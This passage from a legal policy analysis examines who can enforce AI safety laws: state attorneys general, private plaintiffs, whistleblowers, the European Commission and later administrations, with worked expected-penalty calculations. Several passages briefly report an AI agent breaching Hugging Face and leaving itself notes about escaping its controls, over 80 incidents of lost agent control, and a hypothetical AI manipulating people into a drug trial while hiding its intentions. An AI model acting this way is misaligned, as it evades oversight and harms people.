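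Most real pairs fall in between. Let ρ be the correlation between their decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The chance that both forgive is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, so the expected penalty in millions of dollars is 225 − 75ρ. This is less than the developer's gain when ρ exceeds one third.

| Enforcers | How they decide | Chance that all forgive | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
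| One | Alone | 0.5 | $150 million |
| Two | Independently | 0.25 | $225 million |
| Two | With a correlation of 1/3 | 0.33 | $200 million |
| Two | Always together | 0.5 | $150 million |
| Ten | Always together | 0.5 | $150 million |

Ten enforcers who all follow the same president deter no better than one, so enforcers' independence matters more than their number. The size of the penalty each can secure also matters. If the second enforcer decided independently but could secure only $100 million, the expected penalty would be $165 million. The second enforcer would have to be able to secure about $333 million for the developer to break even.

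### State attorneys general

Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, and a president can't dismiss any of them. After the Hugging Face incident, officials from both parties pursued OpenAI. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on 3 August that 15 Republican attorneys general had told the company to preserve evidence. They wanted every record of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

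The letter also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of test that led to the intrusion until it could show it could run such tests responsibly. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had joined the letter, and on 24 August he announced a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). California, which has a Democratic attorney general, served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued in November.

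This is fairly good evidence of independence, because Republican officials challenged OpenAI even though its president is a large donor to the main super PAC supporting Trump. But a letter or a subpoena takes an attorney general little effort, and neither is a penalty.

On 14 October eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, filing separate but coordinated suits in their own state courts, as Zweifel-Keegan describes. They accuse the company of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe, and Boone reports that the alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and damage to children. Coordination lets states share the cost of a case against a rich defendant, but it also makes them more likely to settle together, which brings ρ closer to 1.

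The penalties that states can secure are hard to predict. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000. To reach $500 million, the court would have to find 100,000 violations by each defendant. That is possible because the state also alleges deception, and courts can count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting misleading brochures and other marketing for its pelvic mesh implants.

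A state can also continue a case after the federal government settles, although it may gain little. In 2001 the Bush administration settled the antitrust case against Microsoft that it had inherited from the Clinton administration. Nine states and the District of Columbia refused to join the settlement and asked for tougher restrictions, but the judge rejected most of their requests the following year.

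Criminal law adds more enforcers within each state, because elected local prosecutors bring most state cases. In California, however, an earlier federal conviction or acquittal could block a state prosecution unless the state changes its law.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

A president can't control state enforcers but can try to remove the laws they enforce. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money.

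Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But a federal agency can displace state law if Congress has given it that power, and a state that fears losing money may weaken its own law.

Congress could preempt state laws much more securely. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. Bullock warned that courts would probably interpret that phrase broadly. He would have accepted preemption only of state rules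 on audits, transparency and incident reporting, in exchange for new federal rules on the same subjects.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that exchange, because it limits preemption to roughly those subjects. But its preemption clause has no expiry date, so state rules would remain preempted even if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal ones.

The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives also leaves states one argument for keeping their laws. It bars states from enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, since they took effect before the bill. A court would probably disagree, because the sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws the bill would displace.

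The midterm elections of November 2026 may have reduced the threat to state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the elections, though a federal standard remains possible.

### How a federal settlement could end a state's case

Section 5(p) of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue very large developers that break its rules on independent assessment. They could seek the same federal penalty as the Justice Department, up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill uses nearly identical wording to let states enforce its publication and reporting duties. Under both provisions, the federal attorney general's actions would determine whether a state's case could go ahead.

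| What the federal attorney general does | Effect on a state's case over the same violations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The state may sue |
| Sues first | The state can't sue while the federal case is pending |
| Sues after the state | The state's case stops while the federal case is pending |
| Drops the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits" | The state's case resumes |
| Settles in a binding judgment | The bill has no rule for this |

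Suppose a developer has gone 200 days without hiring an assessor, so it could owe up to $200 million, and California sues. A federal attorney general friendly to the developer then sues over the same 200 days, which stops California's case. A month later the federal government and the developer settle for $2 million, and a judge enters the settlement as a final judgment. Alternatively, the federal government collects nothing and dismisses its case with prejudice, so it can't bring the case again. Courts ordinarily treat such a dismissal as a decision on the merits.

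The developer would argue that the case had ended in a binding resolution, so the condition for lifting the stay could never be met, and that two governments can't collect the same federal penalty in turn. California would reply that the stay applies only "during the pendency" of the federal case and so ends with it. The developer could answer that Congress would then have had little need to add a sentence about when to lift the stay. But that sentence would still be useful if the federal government dropped some violations and pursued others, so California's reply is reasonable.

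This is a reading of an untested bill, and a judge could side with either party. If the developer's reading is right, the federal decision settles both cases, the chance of forgiveness returns to 0.5, and the expected penalty returns to $150 million. Even then, the federal attorney general would have to forgive in public, because the state's case could continue if the federal government did nothing.

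Two other provisions could weaken the states' ability to sue. States could not file while a federal case was pending, but the general five-year limit on suing for federal civil penalties would probably keep running. If the federal government sued first, let its case drag on and then dropped it, it could be too late for anyone else to sue. States must also opt in before they can sue, under regulations that the Under Secretary of Commerce "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, developers could argue that no state had properly opted in.

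Congress could close these gaps with wording such as this:

> A stay ends after 12 months or when the federal action ends, whichever is sooner. A federal settlement or dismissal does not bar a State's action unless the State consented or a court, after hearing the State, found the federal penalty large enough to deter the violation. A later penalty shall be reduced by any sum already paid for the same violation. Time limits do not run against a State while this section prevents it from suing. A State may opt in by written notice, whether or not regulations exist.

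The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 lets state attorneys general enforce federal rules without an automatic stay. They must notify the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which may join the case. In 2025 the bureau dropped suits over savings accounts at Capital One and fraud on the payment network Zelle, giving up its right to bring them again. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued over both within six months. Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, a company in that position could argue that the federal dismissal protects it from a state seeking the same federal penalty.

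### Private lawsuits

People harmed by an AI accident can sue without any official's permission. Under ordinary negligence law, they have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss.

Weil, a law professor, thinks courts define reasonable care too narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. A court would likewise ask whether a developer had run the standard tests, but probably not whether the developer should have built the model at all. Weil expects a developer could escape liability by following industry practice, even if its engineers knew their safeguards were unlikely to hold.

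Weil proposes strict liability, which already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour, however good the cage was. Weil argues that AI development belongs in this category because nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. A developer that had to pay for any harm would have a reason to wait if even the best available precautions were inadequate.

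Weil responds to the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover those risks. This reply is incomplete because a developer may have to pay for all the harm its model does but cannot charge for all the good. For example, scientists who build on a discovery made with the model may never pay the developer. Strict liability could therefore discourage some models that society would want.

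It might not help Hugging Face either. The traditional rule covers physical injury and property damage, so it may not apply to stolen data and credentials. A negligence claim would face a similar problem, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

In one of Weil's examples of a near miss that deserves punitive damages, an AI system manipulates people into joining a drug trial, and some of them suffer serious side effects. A court would award damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the much larger harm that a similar system might do if it hid its intentions and waited for a better opportunity.

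The Constitution may limit this idea. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's ordinary damages would be constitutional. If Hugging Face proved losses of $10 million, a court following that guideline would award less than $100 million in punitive damages, however close the accident had come to a catastrophe. Weil's best answer is an earlier case, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a much higher ratio partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did.

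A president can't pardon a private claim, and a plaintiff who settles usually gets paid, so the developer still bears a cost. This makes private plaintiffs more independent of the president than almost any public enforcer. They are less independent of Congress, which in 2005 protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products and ended cases already under way.

Private suits also leave some risks uncovered. Weil accepts that they work badly when harm comes through a long chain of events. If one laboratory published details that led a rival to rush out a dangerous model, the victims could not realistically sue the first laboratory.

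### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue a company on the federal government's behalf for cheating the government. The company may have to pay three times the loss, and the whistleblower keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed 979 of these suits in fiscal 2024. An employee could bring one against a developer that won a federal contract by lying about its safety tests.

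The insiders who bring these whistleblower suits already have evidence that other private plaintiffs would struggle to get. But the suits are not independent of the president. In *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a whistleblower's suit that it had declined to join at the start, and told judges to grant such requests in all but exceptional cases.

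These whistleblower suits may also be unconstitutional. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed one, *Zafirov*, because she found that a whistleblower who sues for the government exercises executive power without a proper appointment. On appeal, the Justice Department defended the law that allows them. The law's supporters point out that the first Congress passed similar laws and that other courts have upheld this one. *Trump v. Slaughter* gives opponents a new argument, because whistleblowers are even less accountable to the president than the commissioners whose protection from being fired the Supreme Court removed.

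A state could avoid both problems, because the federal rules on presidential power and appointments do not apply to state enforcement. California already lets employees sue for penalties under its labour laws and keep 35 percent of them. It could allow similar suits under SB 53, unless Congress preempted that law first.

The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but Bullock thought this added little because state laws already protected them. He prefers a separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, which would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger even when no law has been broken.

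### The European Commission

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, demand documents, evaluate the models itself, and ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No American official can cancel these measures. A developer with many European customers might fear losing that market more than a fine.

But Washington can put pressure on the Commission. In September 2025 the Commission held back a €2.95 billion fine on Google for several days after its trade commissioner objected. It then imposed the fine, and Trump threatened a trade investigation. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, and the United States soon barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's rules for online platforms. The Commission has continued to fine American companies, including Google again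 in July 2026, so the pressure has not stopped enforcement, though it may have affected the timing or size of fines.

This pressure links the Commission's decisions to the president's, because an administration that forgave a developer at home would be more likely to threaten tariffs on that developer's behalf abroad. The link would be weaker if the president disliked the developer, but such a developer would also be less likely to be forgiven.

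European cases are also slow. Google challenged a 2017 fine over its shopping service until 2024, when it lost in the EU's highest court. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and a court annulled the fine in 2022. Frontier models may go through many generations during cases this long.

### The next administration

A later administration can be the most independent enforcer, particularly if it comes from the other party, but a developer will discount a penalty that may be years away. Suppose the current administration forgives the penalty with probability 0.5, and the next one, four years later, would independently forgive it with the same probability. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $500 million penalty in four years is worth about $342 million today. The expected penalty is then 0.6 × ($250 million + 0.25 × $342 million), or about $201 million, just above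 the $200 million gain from early release. If the developer expected to wait five years, the expected penalty would fall to about $197 million and early release would be profitable.

The next administration also has to act before the time limit expires, which is five years for most federal crimes and civil penalties. If OpenAI broke a federal law in July 2026, the administration that takes office in January 2029 would have about two and a half years to act. Five years is longer than one presidential term, but a friendly president who served two terms could still be in office when the limit expired. Congress could prevent this by extending the limit to ten years, as it already has for some frauds involving banks. It would have to do so before the old limit expired, because under *Stogner v. California* (2003) a legislature can't revive a prosecution after the time limit has passed.

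State time limits for suing can be much shorter. SB 53 does not set one, so California's general one-year limit for penalties owed to the state may apply. If so, a claim over the July 2026 tests could expire in the summer of 2027. The state has four years to sue under the unfair competition law, which gives Bonta another reason to prefer that law.

An enforcer that needs more time can ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period while they negotiate. Companies often sign because the alternative is an immediate lawsuit. A friendly administration has no reason to ask for an agreement, so a law could pause the period automatically while a developer hides a breach.

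A later administration can reopen an investigation that its predecessor abandoned, but usually not a case that its predecessor dismissed with prejudice, as the SEC did with its suits against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance.

Finally, enforcers need the evidence to survive. A request like the one from the 15 states helps, because a company that destroys records after receiving one risks separate penalties. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers and their assessors keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. A ten-year time limit would need an equally long record-keeping rule. States that opted in would receive their own copies of the reports, so a friendly administration could not suppress them.

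### The case against many enforcers

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one set of rules. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", as quoted by DLA Piper. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's aim as avoiding a patchwork of state regulations. If one state required a developer to publish a test result and another required it to keep the result secret, the developer could not obey both. But Bullock describes the current transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. More states may legislate, however, and their rules may conflict.

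Several enforcers can also punish the same breach more than once. If two could each collect $500 million, a developer might pay $1 billion for one early release. An offset, like the one in the suggested wording above, would prevent this within a single law. An offset between California and the European Commission is harder to arrange because they enforce different laws for different people.

Political prosecution is a more serious worry, because many attorneys general want to become governors or senators. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly in answers about antisemitism. Having many enforcers makes it unlikely that all of them will forgive a reckless developer, but it also makes it likely that at least one will bring an unjustified case. If each of 50 attorneys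 general independently had a 2 percent chance of bringing such a case against a careful developer, the developer would have a 64 percent chance of facing at least one.

Courts offer some protection from retaliatory investigations. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the Texas attorney general from investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because the investigation was probably retaliation for its journalism. Developers would still have to pay for lawyers and wait for a ruling. A law could reduce the risk by letting states sue only over breaches of specific duties, such as the duty to report an incident, that leave less room for political judgment.

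States also have limited expertise. Bullock argues that Illinois, even at its best, has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to run a complicated audit system. He also points out that Elon Musk's xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. These are good reasons to let federal experts write the technical standards.

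They are weaker reasons to stop states from suing. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, a state investigation uncovered incidents that the company had not made public. The FRONTIER Act would also let licensed assessors refer violations directly to states.

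Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups proposed a compromise in a September letter to the Senate: Congress would set a strong federal floor and let states go beyond it. A floor would protect people in states with no AI law, and stricter states could keep their own penalties if the federal government stopped enforcing. But the compromise wouldn't satisfy the sponsors, because developers would still face different rules in different states.

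Congress could instead pass a single national set of duties for developers and let every state sue to enforce it, without an automatic stay. A later Congress could still weaken those duties for everyone at once, and protection against that is the main advantage of letting states keep their own laws.
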